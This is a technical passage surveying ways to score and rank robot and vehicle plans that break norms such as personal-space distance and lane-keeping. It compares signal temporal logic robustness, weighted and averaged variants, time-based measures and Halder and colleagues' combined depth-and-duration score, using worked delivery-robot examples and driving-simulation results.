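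Counting the parts each plan satisfies ranks the plans. When the norm is written as G[0,9](d ≥ 1.0 m), it has ten parts one level below the top, one for each time step. But it can also be written as two halves, G[0,4](d ≥ 1.0 m) ∧ G[5,9](d ≥ 1.0 m).

| Plan | Steps obeyed, out of 10 | Rank as one formula | Halves obeyed, out of 2 | Rank as two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
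| C | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

When the norm is written as one formula, the ranking is the same as for counting erased steps. When it is split into two halves, plan C overtakes plan D because C's three bad steps all fall in the second half, while D has one in each half. The faster version based on fractions gives the same scores for both ways of writing the norm, but only because the halves are equal in length. If the user splits the norm into steps 0–1 and steps 2–9, plan D comes first with 0.875 and plan A drops to third with 0.75.

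### Visiting rooms and weighing norms

Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska argue that the distance measure Lacerda and colleagues adopted suits only coverage tasks, such as visiting three regions in any order, and produces undesirable behaviour in other tasks.

In the carpet and slippers task, for example, a robot that crosses the carpet puts the automaton into a state with no path to acceptance, so it earns no reward for reaching the slippers afterwards. It also earns no reward for staying where it is, but that takes less time.

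Partial credit can also give bad results when a task's steps must happen in order. Suppose the robot must fetch a cup and take it to the kitchen, F(cup ∧ F kitchen), but the kitchen is locked. Under the 2019 formula, picking up the cup reduces the distance from 2 to 1, so the robot collects the cup and then stops. This is probably worse for the owner than leaving the cup where it was, whereas inspecting two of three rooms is usually worth about two thirds of the full job.

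Prohibitions also stop affecting the score once the robot can make no further progress. In the fire-exit example, suppose the robot has visited one room and finds the other locked. The plan ends there, so parking on the fire exit would not change the score. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this because suspending a norm always adds to the cost. The progress measure also has no weights, so it cannot rank crossing a carpet as less serious than missing the slippers.

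Lacerda and colleagues concede that weighted skipping, their term for the approach of the carpet and slippers planner, lets a robot enter a forbidden region to reach an otherwise unreachable goal, and that their own method does not. They argue that their method, progress, needs much less computation. They adapted weighted skipping to uncertain worlds and ran both methods on the same office. They did not test the later method of Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, which already handles uncertain worlds and can give smaller models than weighted skipping. Their implementation of weighted skipping ran out of memory with three rooms to visit in an eight-room building. In a six-room building it needed about 17 million states and transitions for four visits and ran out of memory at five. The model for the progress method stayed close in size to the model of the building.

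This is a good reason to use progress for patrols with locked doors, but it doesn't answer the objection that progress gives the wrong credit on other tasks. The designer can avoid that problem by writing the acceptable fallbacks into the formula, as Lacerda and colleagues did for a delivery task in an office of more than 2,000 square metres. The robot finishes the task if the sender never hands over the object, if the recipient takes it, or if the robot returns it to the sender. It must then drive to a resting place so that it doesn't stand awkwardly next to the person. The robot's software built the model, solved it and prepared the plan in under seven seconds. Because the formula covers an absent recipient, the robot doesn't need partial credit to decide what to do with the object.

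## Scoring a plan by its worst moment: robustness in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the measured distance, which is lost in true-or-false statements, so passing at 0.4 m can get a different score from passing at 0.9 m.

The standard score is space robustness, usually called robustness. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed it for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. They compare two signals that both obey the rule that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. One signal only just obeys, and a little random noise is enough to make it fail. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the score for STL.

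### From single margins to a whole formula

Each basic statement has a margin, which is how far the quantity is on the right side of its threshold. For d ≥ 1.0 m the margin is d − 1.0, so a pass at 0.4 m has a margin of −0.6. The rest of the formula combines these margins, working from the inside out:

- ¬φ: the score of φ with its sign reversed
- φ ∧ ψ: the smaller of the two scores
- φ ∨ ψ: the larger of the two scores
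- G[a,b] φ: the smallest score of φ at any step from a to b
- F[a,b] φ: the largest score of φ at any step from a to b
- φ U[a,b] ψ: for each step from a to b, the smaller of ψ's score there and φ's lowest score before it; then the largest of these values

"If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its score is the larger of −φ and ψ.

Suppose a robot that comes closer than 1.0 m to a person must back off to at least 1.5 m within two steps. For steps 0 to 3, the norm is G[0,3](d < 1.0 → F[0,2](d ≥ 1.5)).

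| Step | Distance d | Margin for not being close (d − 1.0) | Best margin for backing off within two steps | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last rows also use the distances at steps 4 and 5, which are 1.4 and 1.8 m. "Always" takes the smallest value in the last column, so the plan scores −0.2. At step 1 the robot was 0.3 m too close, and by step 3 it had backed off to 1.3 m, which is 0.2 m short. Correcting either shortfall would satisfy the norm, so the score reflects the smaller correction. Raising the distance at step 3 to 1.5 m would make the whole plan comply.

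### What the number guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas measure the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment. They prove that if a signal has a nonzero score r, every signal less than |r| away from it gets the same verdict, whether the formula is obeyed or broken. In the example, changing the plan by less than 0.2 m at each step therefore cannot make it comply.

This gives the score a physical meaning that a count of erased steps lacks. If a sensor is accurate to 0.05 m, a plan with a measured score of −0.1 has definitely broken the norm, but if the sensor is accurate only to 0.15 m, the plan may have complied.

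The guarantee works in only one direction, because the true distance to the opposite verdict can be larger than the score. In one of their examples, the signal is constantly 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Its margin is 1 for each interval, so the score is 1. But the two intervals together cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 without breaking the rule. Writing the rule as a single interval would give a score of 2, so two formulas with the same meaning can have different scores.

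For broken norms, the gap between the score and the change needed to comply can be widest when norms conflict. Suppose a robot has to pass between two people who stand 1.6 m apart, and must keep 1.0 m from each. At the midpoint it is 0.8 m from both, so it scores −0.2, but moving it 0.2 m would not make it comply, because no position between them satisfies both norms. The score still leads to a reasonable choice. Moving 0.2 m towards one person would give the other the full 1.0 m but lower the score to −0.4, so the planner keeps to the middle. Erasure, with a separate norm for each person, would favour crowding one of them, because that breaks only one norm.

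### The four delivery plans

Halder and colleagues turn robustness into a violation penalty by flipping the sign of negative scores and setting positive ones to zero. For the norm G(d ≥ 1.0 m), the penalty is the plan's largest shortfall below 1.0 m.

| Plan | Robustness | Violation cost | Rank | Rank by erased steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
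| A | −0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |

Plan B is now the least bad, although it breaks the norm for the longest time, and plan A is the worst because of its single pass at 0.4 m.

Robustness avoids several problems with the earlier measures. Splitting the norm into two halves doesn't change any score, because the smaller of the two minimums is the overall minimum. Halving the step length doesn't change the scores either, unless the shorter steps reveal a deeper shortfall. If the distance in plan B briefly rose to 1.01 m, the count of episodes would double, but the plan's robustness would stay at −0.1. However, one faulty reading can decide the result. If the sensor wrongly reported 0.2 m at a single step, plan B would score −0.8 and become the worst plan.

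### Repeating a violation for free

Plan D comes within 0.8 m of someone twice, and it would score −0.2 if it did so only once. The reason is general. Let m be the worst margin so far. The score of the whole plan under an "always" norm is

min(m, the smallest margin from now on),

so later steps matter only if they go below m. Once plan A has passed someone at 0.4 m, the robot could stay at 0.4 m from people for the remaining eight steps and still score −0.6.

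The allowance also applies before the worst moment. If every available plan includes a shortfall of 0.6 m somewhere, then every plan that never exceeds 0.6 m has the best possible score. The score doesn't favour short or rare violations, and a secondary goal can favour longer ones. For example, if one doorway made a pass at 0.4 m unavoidable, a planner that breaks ties by travel time would pass everyone at 0.4 m whenever that saved a second. Halder and colleagues describe two overtaking manoeuvres that score the same for lane-keeping because they deviate equally far from the lane, though only one car returns to its lane.

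Runtime monitors, programs that watch a system while it operates, have the same problem. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10. The vehicle exceeds the limit at time 20, and by time 30 the monitor's upper bound on robustness has fallen to −5, where it stays. The monitor therefore reports neither the end of the violation at time 35 nor a new one from 40 to 45. The paper's alternative reports at each moment how far the current value is from contributing to a violation, which reveals both episodes. But to compare whole plans, a planner would still have to combine the resulting series of numbers, for instance by averaging or adding them.

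*Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem for controllers that repeatedly plan a short stretch ahead and carry out only the start of it. Its score, robustness-to-go, depends only on the rest of the trajectory and on what the formula still requires. In simulation it gave better results than traditional robustness. But formula progression, the usual way to work out what a formula still requires, reduces a broken safety rule to "false", so the score can no longer distinguish one continuation from another. The designer would have to reinstate the norm after each breach. Even then, if a deep violation still lies ahead, shallower ones before it would not affect the score.

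### Metres against kilometres per hour

Within one basic norm, the designer doesn't have to decide whether a shortfall of 0.6 m is six times or thirty-six times as bad as one of 0.1 m. Let h(t) be the margin at step t, and let g be any increasing function with g(0) = 0. Then

min g(h(t)) = g(min h(t)),

so rescaling every margin with g changes the scores but keeps the ranking. Keeping the threshold at zero ensures that a negative score still means a violation. Squaring the shortfalls, for example, turns the costs of plans B, D, C and A into 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, in the same order. A sum would not be as stable. Adding up the shortfalls puts D (0.4) ahead of B (0.5), while adding up their squares puts B (0.05) ahead of D (0.08).

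This advantage disappears when a formula joins norms about different quantities. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1.0 m from people and move no faster than 3 km/h. One plan passes someone at 0.6 m at a permitted speed and scores −0.4. Another keeps its distance but reaches 3.9 km/h and scores −0.9, so the first plan ranks as less bad. If the designer records speed in metres per second instead, the second plan scores −0.25 and ranks as less bad, although neither plan has changed.

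Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, point out that a score which mixes units has no direct physical interpretation, and that their own logic inherits this limitation from STL. They suggest normalising each quantity by dividing it by its known operating range. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, call normalisation "essential in practice". In their example, a robot's position ranges from 0 to 10 and must exceed 5, while its battery level ranges from 0 to 100 and must exceed 30. At position 6 the robot scores 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100. After normalisation, the position margin is 0.1 and the battery margin at level 31 is 0.01, so the battery determines the score.

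The result then depends on the ranges. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a paper on searching for inputs that make a system break its requirements, gives an example with vehicle speed and engine speed. Scaling both by one common range turns a comfortable speed margin of 45 into about 0.02, which wrongly suggests that a violation is near. The paper's method instead uses the range for the part of the formula that determines the score.

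Scaling each quantity by its own range can still give odd results for norms. In the speed example, the largest possible shortfall in distance is 1.0 m. If the robot's top speed is 6 km/h, it can exceed the limit by at most 3 km/h, so the speeding plan scores −0.3, which is better than the close pass at −0.4. If the top speed is 5 km/h, the speeding plan scores −0.45, which is worse than the close pass. The same speeding therefore counts as a worse violation when the robot has a lower top speed.

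### Weighted signal temporal logic

A designer can instead state how much each norm matters. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, attach positive weights to the parts of a formula and to moments in time. The weights change a plan's score but not whether the plan satisfies the formula.

For norms joined by "and", their weighted version of robustness first divides each weight by the total. It then multiplies a broken norm's score by the norm's share of the weight, and an obeyed norm's score by one minus that share. Either way, a heavier weight lowers the norm's score, so the norm is more likely to determine the minimum. In their example, the norms "stay above 1" and "stay below 3" have weights 4 and 2. The more important norm determines the score both for a signal that misses both norms by 0.25, which scores 2/3 × (−0.25),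 or about −0.17, and for one that obeys both by 0.25, which scores 1/3 × 0.25, or about 0.08.

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a simpler rule that multiplies each score by its weight and takes the minimum. For a set of broken norms with fixed weights, the two rules differ only by a common factor, so they give the same ranking.

Weights set how violations of different norms compare. Giving the distance norm a weight of 3 per metre and the speed norm 1 per km/h means that being 1 m too close is as bad as driving 3 km/h too fast. The close pass then scores −1.2 and the speeding plan −0.9. If the units change, the weight must change to match, but the designer has at least made the comparison explicit. Halder and colleagues object that weights are hard to tune because they depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often need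 normalisation.

A designer can use weights to make some moments matter more. If the designer triples the weight of the last three steps because the handover is delicate, plan C scores −0.9 under the simpler rule and becomes the worst of the four. Taken literally, the 2020 formula divides the weights of an "always" norm by their total over the interval, so with equal weights a shortfall counts for one tenth of its size in a norm that lasts ten steps and one half in a norm that lasts two. The paper's worked example leaves out this division, and a designer who wants a shortfall to count the same however long the norm lasts should do so too.

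Repeating a violation still doesn't worsen the score unless the repeat is more severe. Joining norms with "and" has a similar effect, because only the worst weighted violation counts. With weights of 3 for distance and 1 for speed, an unavoidable shortfall of 0.4 m scores the same as speeding by 1.2 km/h, so any speeding up to that amount leaves the score unchanged. Halder and colleagues avoid this by scoring each norm separately and comparing plans on the norms in order of priority.

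The 2020 paper applies weights to a conflict in which a car must either drive through a blocked area or leave its lane. With equal weights the two trajectories tie, and a higher weight on avoiding the blocked area makes leaving the lane the less bad choice. This calculation compares two given trajectories using an averaged score. The paper's planner accepts only plans with a positive score, so it would find no plan for that car. The paper tests the planner on a task the robot could complete, where the weights determined which of two equally good regions the robot visited.

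### Finding the plan with the highest score

A planner that has to handle conflicts must therefore allow negative scores. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) describes a controller that switches to a relaxed, minimally violating constraint when it cannot meet the original. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) also starts from the standard minimum-and-maximum score and repairs specifications that the controller cannot meet.

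Many planners turn the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For "always", the planner looks for the largest number r that is no greater than any of the margins. "Eventually" is harder because the planner also has to choose the moment that counts, which takes a yes-or-no variable for each step. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses an encoding of this kind, with a real-valued variable for the robustness and yes-or-no variables that mark when the formula holds. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues' 2019 paper, a robot has to stay in its starting area, visit two regions in turn and avoid an obstacle over 15 steps, and the program needs 95 continuous and 70 yes-or-no variables. The computing time can grow exponentially with the number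 of yes-or-no variables, and the method needs a linear model of the robot's motion.

Other planners replace the minimum with a smooth function, so that they can improve a plan step by step along the slope of the score. A common choice for the margins x₁, x₂, … is

−(1/β) · ln(e^(−βx₁) + e^(−βx₂) + …),

which approaches the true minimum as β grows. In a test with β = 10, Mehdipour and colleagues found an approximate score of 0.424 for a plan whose true score was 0.461. The errors can also hide a violation, since a formula with "or" or "eventually" may have a positive approximate score when the true one is negative.

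When a violation is unavoidable, the smooth minimum also makes the score depend on how long the violation lasts. If k steps share the same shortfall and all other margins are large, the smooth score is lower than the true one by ln(k)/β. At β = 10, plan B scores about −0.26 and plan D about −0.27, so B is barely ahead. At β = 5 they score −0.42 and −0.34, and D becomes the least bad plan. A designer who lowers β to make the search easier may change which plan the robot carries out.

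## Combining depth and duration: the 2026 overtaking tests

Halder and colleagues compare ways of scoring both how far a car strays over the line and how long it stays there, using a case where the car can only pass a broken-down vehicle in its lane by crossing the line. Their planner runs only when an ordinary planner has found no trajectory that obeys every norm and a repair step has also failed. An operator or an automated check should then approve its proposed trajectory. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

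The example has three norms in strict order of priority: avoid collisions, make progress, and stay in the lane. The best trajectory passes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane. The worst-moment score gives it the same lane-keeping penalty as a trajectory that strays equally far and never returns, so a better measure must account for duration.

### Scores that count time

Alongside the worst-moment score, Donzé and Maler defined time robustness, which measures how far a signal can shift in time before the verdict changes. Schön and Lindemann (2026) compare the two scores in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, with signals that must reach a certain level within a time window. One signal tolerates more error in its value than another but less error in its timing, so the scores rank the two in opposite orders.

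The usual calculation counts how many steps a condition stays broken after the first. Plan B, in which the delivery robot is too close at steps 2 to 6, scores 4. Plan C scores 2 if the count stops at the end of the plan. Plans A and D score 0 because none of their violations lasts more than one step. A planner that used this score alone would treat A and D as compliant, though counting the first step as well would fix that.

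A variant called combined-time robustness counts how far the condition stays broken in both directions from each step. Plan B then has a violation score of 2, from the two steps on either side of step 4. Plan C also scores 2, because no step follows its last one to end the count on that side. A three-second violation and a five-second violation therefore get the same score. Depth has no effect in either version, so five seconds at 0.1 m from a person score the same as five seconds at 0.9 m.

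A simpler score is the fraction of steps in violation, which is the number of erased steps divided by ten. It gives plan A 0.1, D 0.2, C 0.3 and B 0.5.

The designer can also write the permitted time into the norm. Ordinary STL cannot express the total time for which a condition holds within an interval. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* adds an operator that counts the steps at which the condition holds and compares the count with a threshold. Plans A and D satisfy the norm "no more than two seconds in all below 1.0 m", while B and C violate it. This suits a designer who regards short breaches as harmless, but it only changes how much time in breach is allowed and does not account for depth.

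### Averaging the shortfalls

The arithmetic-geometric mean score of Mehdipour and colleagues keeps the depth of every broken step. For an "always" norm that a plan breaks, the score is

(1/N) · Σ min(0, margin at step i),

where N is the number of steps the norm covers. They scale all quantities to a common range first. Duration-severity robustness, another measure in Halder and colleagues' comparison, has the same formula for this case.

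The cost is then the mean shortfall, which is 0.04 m for plan D, 0.05 for B, 0.06 for A and 0.09 for C. All four plans last ten steps, so the total shortfalls of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 give the same ranking. Being 0.6 m too close for one second counts the same as being 0.1 m too close for six. Plan D's second approach now adds to its cost, and plan C becomes the worst because it combines moderate depth with moderate duration.

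When a plan obeys the norm, Mehdipour and colleagues use a geometric mean instead, so a larger margin at any step still raises the score. This makes plans more resistant to disturbance. In one test, a simulated robot had to visit two regions in turn. The researchers compared a plan that maximised a smooth version of the worst-moment score with one that maximised the averaged score, adding random noise to the robot's controls. Over 100 simulations, the robot failed 58 percent of the time with the first plan and 41 percent with the second. This supports averaging for tasks that a robot can complete, but it doesn't show how to rank violations.

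Averaging works less well for unfinished tasks. Suppose a robot has four steps to reach the kitchen, and its normalised distance from the kitchen is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.2. Another robot stays at 0.3 throughout. The worst-moment score for "eventually" uses the closest approach, so the first robot does better, with 0.2 against 0.3. Mehdipour and colleagues' formula for a failed "eventually" norm gives a violation of about 0.48 for the first robot and 0.30 for the second. The first robot got closer to the kitchen, but its violation is larger because it started further away.

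### Longer plans look better

Dividing by N causes a problem when plans differ in length. Suppose one route takes ten steps and passes one person at 0.4 m. Its mean shortfall is 0.6/10, or 0.06. Another route takes thirty steps and passes two people at that distance, so its mean is 1.2/30, or 0.04. The second route scores better despite crowding two people, because the extra harmless steps dilute both violations. A robot could lower its mean by driving around an empty hall before arriving. Summing the shortfalls without dividing removes this incentive.

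The driving tests of Halder and colleagues do not expose this problem, because every candidate trajectory covers the same three seconds.

Dilution also happens inside a formula. Suppose the designer splits the personal-space norm into G[0,1](d ≥ 1.0 m) ∧ G[2,9](d ≥ 1.0 m), which means the same thing. The averaged violation score takes the mean within each part and then the mean of the two parts. Plan A's single bad step falls in the two-step part, so its score rises from 0.06 to 0.15. Plans D, B and C score about 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06, with D still slightly ahead of B, so Plan A drops from third place to last.

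*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) defines a continuous-time version of the score by replacing the sums with integrals. The integrals weight each violation by its duration, which helps when steps have unequal lengths. But dividing by the length of the interval still dilutes the violations.

### Making depth count more

The mean gives each additional centimetre of shortfall the same weight. In *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026) argue that people's preferences don't work this way. In a narrow passage with a 50 cm margin, being 10 cm off the desired path may be fine, while being 40 cm off is much worse and close to a real danger of collision. In a wide corridor, being 40 cm off may be normal.

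A power mean can capture the first half of this argument. If sᵢ is the shortfall at step i, the cost is

((1/N) · Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary mean, and as p grows it approaches the worst shortfall. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) uses this property to build a smooth score, so a planner can improve a plan step by step by following the score's slope. With p = 2, a shortfall of 40 cm counts sixteen times as much as one of 10 cm before the final root. The measure also needs a threshold or weight that changes with the surroundings to reflect the second half of the argument, that the same shortfall matters less in a wide corridor.

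For the delivery plans, the squared shortfalls add up to 0.05 for B, 0.08 for D, 0.27 for C and 0.36 for A. This is the same order as ranking the plans by their worst moment, but a second approach would now raise the total.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time robustness (further steps) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | A and D tie |
| Fraction of steps in violation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
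| Mean shortfall (m) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | D |
| Power mean with p = 2 (m) | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 | B |
| Worst shortfall (m) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | B |

For plans of equal length, raising the exponent p moves the measure from counting broken steps toward considering only the worst one. When p is close to 0, every broken step counts about the same, so plan A is the least bad. Plan D becomes the least bad at p ≈ 0.63, and plan B at p ≈ 1.32. The choice of p therefore determines which plan ranks best, even when a designer picks 1 or 2 only because it is a round number.

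### Averages across several norms

Halder and colleagues object to averaging when a formula combines different norms. If a plan breaks one norm by 100 and satisfies another by 0.1, the power mean with exponent 1 gives about −50. They think this severely understates the violation and hides which norm was broken.

The halving alone doesn't change which plan scores best, because it applies equally to every plan scored with the same formula. The larger problem is that a plan breaking both norms by 50 also scores −50. Some designers may accept that tie, but one who wants to know whether anything went badly wrong would not.

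Alternatives joined by "or" give a stronger reason for concern about the power-mean formula. Suppose a robot may deliver a parcel either to the front desk or to an office, and it stops 0.1 m short of the desk while the office is 100 m away. The worst-moment score is 0.1, the robot's distance from success. The power-mean formula gives about 71 with the exponent of 2 that Halder and colleagues use in their experiments. Most of this comes from the office, where the robot did not need to go. Duration-severity robustness avoids the problem because it takes the better of two failed alternatives.

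### Adding depth to the remaining time

Halder and colleagues propose to combine depth and duration inside each basic condition and to keep the ordinary minimum and maximum everywhere else. They call the result space-left-time robustness. If the condition fails at step k, the cost at that step is

max over τ of (τ + size of the margin at step k + τ),

where τ counts further steps and the condition must stay broken from step k to step k + τ. An "always" norm takes the largest of these costs.

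An implementer has to add the absolute value of the margin. If a plan is 0.6 m too close for a single step, the margin is −0.6 and there are no further steps. Adding the signed margin would give a sum of −0.6. The measure puts a minus sign in front of every broken condition, so the result would be +0.6, and the plan would appear to comply with room to spare.

Suppose a car is already 1.0 m over the line. One plan brings it back steadily, with deviations of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and then 0 m. Another keeps it at 1.0 m for all fifteen remaining steps. Both have a worst-moment cost of 1.0. Under the combined measure, the first plan costs 4.2, from the fifth step (4 + 0.2), and the second costs 16. A third plan that reduces the deviation to 0.2 m by the last step costs about 15.2. Time robustness would give the second and third plans the same cost, so it would not reward the car for getting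 closer to its lane.

Adding metres to steps requires deciding how many metres each step counts as. In the driving experiments, each further step of 0.2 seconds adds 1 to the cost, as much as an extra metre of deviation. The delivery plans show how much this choice matters. Let w be a weight on duration, and let each further step add w/9, since the last step is number 9.

| Weight w | Each further second adds | A | B | C | D | Least bad |
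|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.20 | B |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.20 | D |
| 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 4.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | D |

Plan B is the least bad when w is below 0.225, that is, when a further second counts for less than 2.5 cm of depth. Above 0.225, plan D is the least bad. The last row uses the trade-off between depth and duration from the driving experiments, where duration outweighs depth so heavily that five seconds at 0.9 m count as almost seven times as bad as one second at 0.4 m.

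Grover and colleagues describe a case where a score of −20 could mean that a room is 20 degrees too cold or that a robot is 2 cm too close to the wall, because the formula joins temperature in degrees with distance in millimetres. The combined measure has the same ambiguity within a single norm, where a value of 3 could mean 3 m over the line for an instant or barely over the line for 0.6 seconds. Halder and colleagues also use the same weight for every condition, so an extra 0.2 seconds counts as much as one metre in a distance norm and as much as one unit of speed in a speed norm.

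Plan D ranks best partly because the measure does not count repetition. It adds up time only within an unbroken violation, and if there are several separate violations, it takes the cost of the worst one. A robot that came within 0.8 m of someone every other second for an hour would have the same cost as plan D, 0.2. Momentary interruptions also lower the cost. If the distance in plan B rose to 1.01 m at step 4, its cost at w = 1 would fall from 0.54 to 0.21, while the mean shortfall would fall only from 0.05 to 0.04.

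The order of events within a violation also matters. With w = 1, shortfalls of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 m in three consecutive steps cost 0.6. In the reverse order they cost 0.82, because the deepest shortfall comes two steps into the violation. A planner using this measure therefore prefers a robot that errs early and corrects itself to one that drifts further off. That may be sensible for a car leaving its lane, but it is less obviously right for a robot that startles someone at the first moment.

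### Two numbers instead of one

Schön and Lindemann regard scores that combine depth and time into one number as "merely heuristics". They look instead for the combinations of error that a trajectory can tolerate, such as 2 m of position error together with 3 seconds of delay. Reporting the largest tolerable position error and the largest tolerable delay separately would be too optimistic, because a trajectory may tolerate either error alone but fail when both occur. They therefore use a Pareto set, which contains the tolerable pairs in which neither error can increase without the other decreasing. They compute such a set for the flight path of a simulated F-16 jet that must avoid a no-fly zone, where delays can affect each coordinate separately.

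This definition covers trajectories that obey the norm. If a trajectory breaks the norm, it already fails with no error at all, so no pair qualifies and the set is empty. All violating plans end up with the same empty set. Their idea still helps if each plan gets a pair made of its worst shortfall and its number of broken steps:

| Plan | Worst shortfall (m) | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 |
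| B | 0.1 | 5 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 |
| D | 0.2 | 2 |

Plan D is better than plan C on both depth and duration, so no rule for trading one against the other can make C the least bad. Plan C could win only if its bad steps counted for less because they come last. The choice among plans A, B and D depends on how many seconds of mild crowding the designer considers as bad as a moment of severe crowding. With a single score, a formula settles that question, while a set of depth and duration pairs would leave it to a person. Leaving it to a person is practical when a designer reviews plans in advance, but much less so when a car has to choose within a fraction of a second.

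### The overtaking and intersection tests

Halder and colleagues scored 21 hand-made trajectories for lane-keeping at two moments of the overtaking manoeuvre. At the later moment, the car is outside its lane, and trajectories 10 to 20 steer back towards it. All eleven received the same worst-moment score, and a smooth approximation of the minimum gave nearly identical values for trajectories 12 to 20. Combined-time robustness could single out only trajectories 18 to 20, which bring the car completely back into the lane. At the earlier moment, combined-time robustness also tied trajectories 7 to 13, but this does not matter for a violation cost because they all stay in the lane and so comply.

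The power mean, duration-severity robustness and the combined measure separated the trajectories well at both moments. The test is therefore good evidence against using the worst moment or the duration alone, but it gives no reason to prefer the combined measure to an average. The argument for that preference is the objection to averaging across norms. The test also checks only whether a measure gives different manoeuvres different numbers, and a measure that ranks them badly could do that too.

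The other comparison used a simulated intersection from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios for testing planners. The car wants to turn left while an ambulance approaches from behind, other vehicles have priority, and an impatient driver is about to cut in. The planner had twelve norms in priority order, including collision avoidance, safe distance, staying in lane, the speed limit and keeping to a schedule. It planned three seconds ahead, carried out the first 0.2 seconds of the plan and planned again, 70 times in all.

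With the combined measure, the car moved right to let the ambulance pass, returned to its lane and planned to cross. It braked hard when the impatient driver cut in, then followed that car through. When Halder and colleagues repeated the run with other measures, the car also moved over for the ambulance and came back, except with combined-time robustness, when it drove off the road and did not return. This is probably because, as the hand-made trajectories show, steering towards the lane scores no better than steering away unless the car can get fully back into its lane within the three-second horizon.

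With the worst-moment score, the car did return, although its lane-keeping score stayed negative after it first left the lane. The measure was usable in this scenario but less informative. These results come from one scenario with one executed trajectory per measure, so they show that a time-only score can fail badly but give little evidence of how often it does.

The largest experiment, over 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios, compared computing time. The combined measure requires checking many stretches of time, but the program calculates each margin only once and stores it, so the extra work is small.

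| Measure | Time to score one trajectory for lane-keeping (µs) | Time to plan once (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | 0.87 | 355.4 |
| Duration-severity | 0.89 | 355.9 |
| Power mean | 1.05 | 366.8 |
| Combined-time | 1.62 | 373.1 |
| Combined depth and duration | 1.64 | 377.0 |

Planning time differs by about 6 percent between the first and last rows, so speed is not a reason to choose one measure over another. But every planning time is longer than the 0.2 seconds the car drives before it needs the next plan. The simulation can wait for the planner, but a real car would need faster software or hardware, or longer steps. Halder and colleagues did not compare the quality of the trajectories across the 1,750 scenarios, because quality depends heavily on the parameters and norms. The evidence on behaviour therefore comes from the overtaking example and the single intersection.

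### Rounding costs into severity levels

Before comparing trajectories, the planner rounds each norm's cost to a severity level, where level 0 means compliance and each higher level covers a range of costs. It then combines the levels into one whole number, with the highest-priority norm in the leading binary digits. In the overtaking example, the trajectory that collides has level 1 for collision, 4 for progress and 0 for lane-keeping, so its number is 1 × 32 + 4 × 4 + 0 = 48. The trajectory that passes and returns has levels 0, 1 and 1, which gives 5.

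With a single number, the planner can find the best trajectory in one search. The usual alternative optimises the norms one after another, and each later search considers only trajectories that match the best values found so far. In the 1,750 scenarios, the sequential method averaged 4.9 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds for the single search, and found no acceptable trajectory in 51.3 percent of cases.

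Rounding can reverse the order of two plans. Suppose two trajectories avoid a collision, and these are their exact costs:

| Trajectory | Progress | Lane-keeping |
|---|---|---|
| c | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| a | 6.5 | 3.2 |

Progress has priority over lane-keeping, so trajectory c ranks above trajectory a when their exact costs are compared. If one severity level covers progress costs from 5 to 7, both trajectories get the same level for progress, and a ranks higher because it does better on lane-keeping.

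A designer may well want this reversal. Under strict priorities on exact costs, the 2013 planner took very long detours for small reductions in violation. Levels treat small differences as ties, so c's slight advantage in progress no longer outweighs twice the lane violation. But the effect depends on where the boundaries lie. With a boundary at 6 instead of 7, c would win again, and nearly equal costs of 5.99 and 6.01 would fall into different levels.

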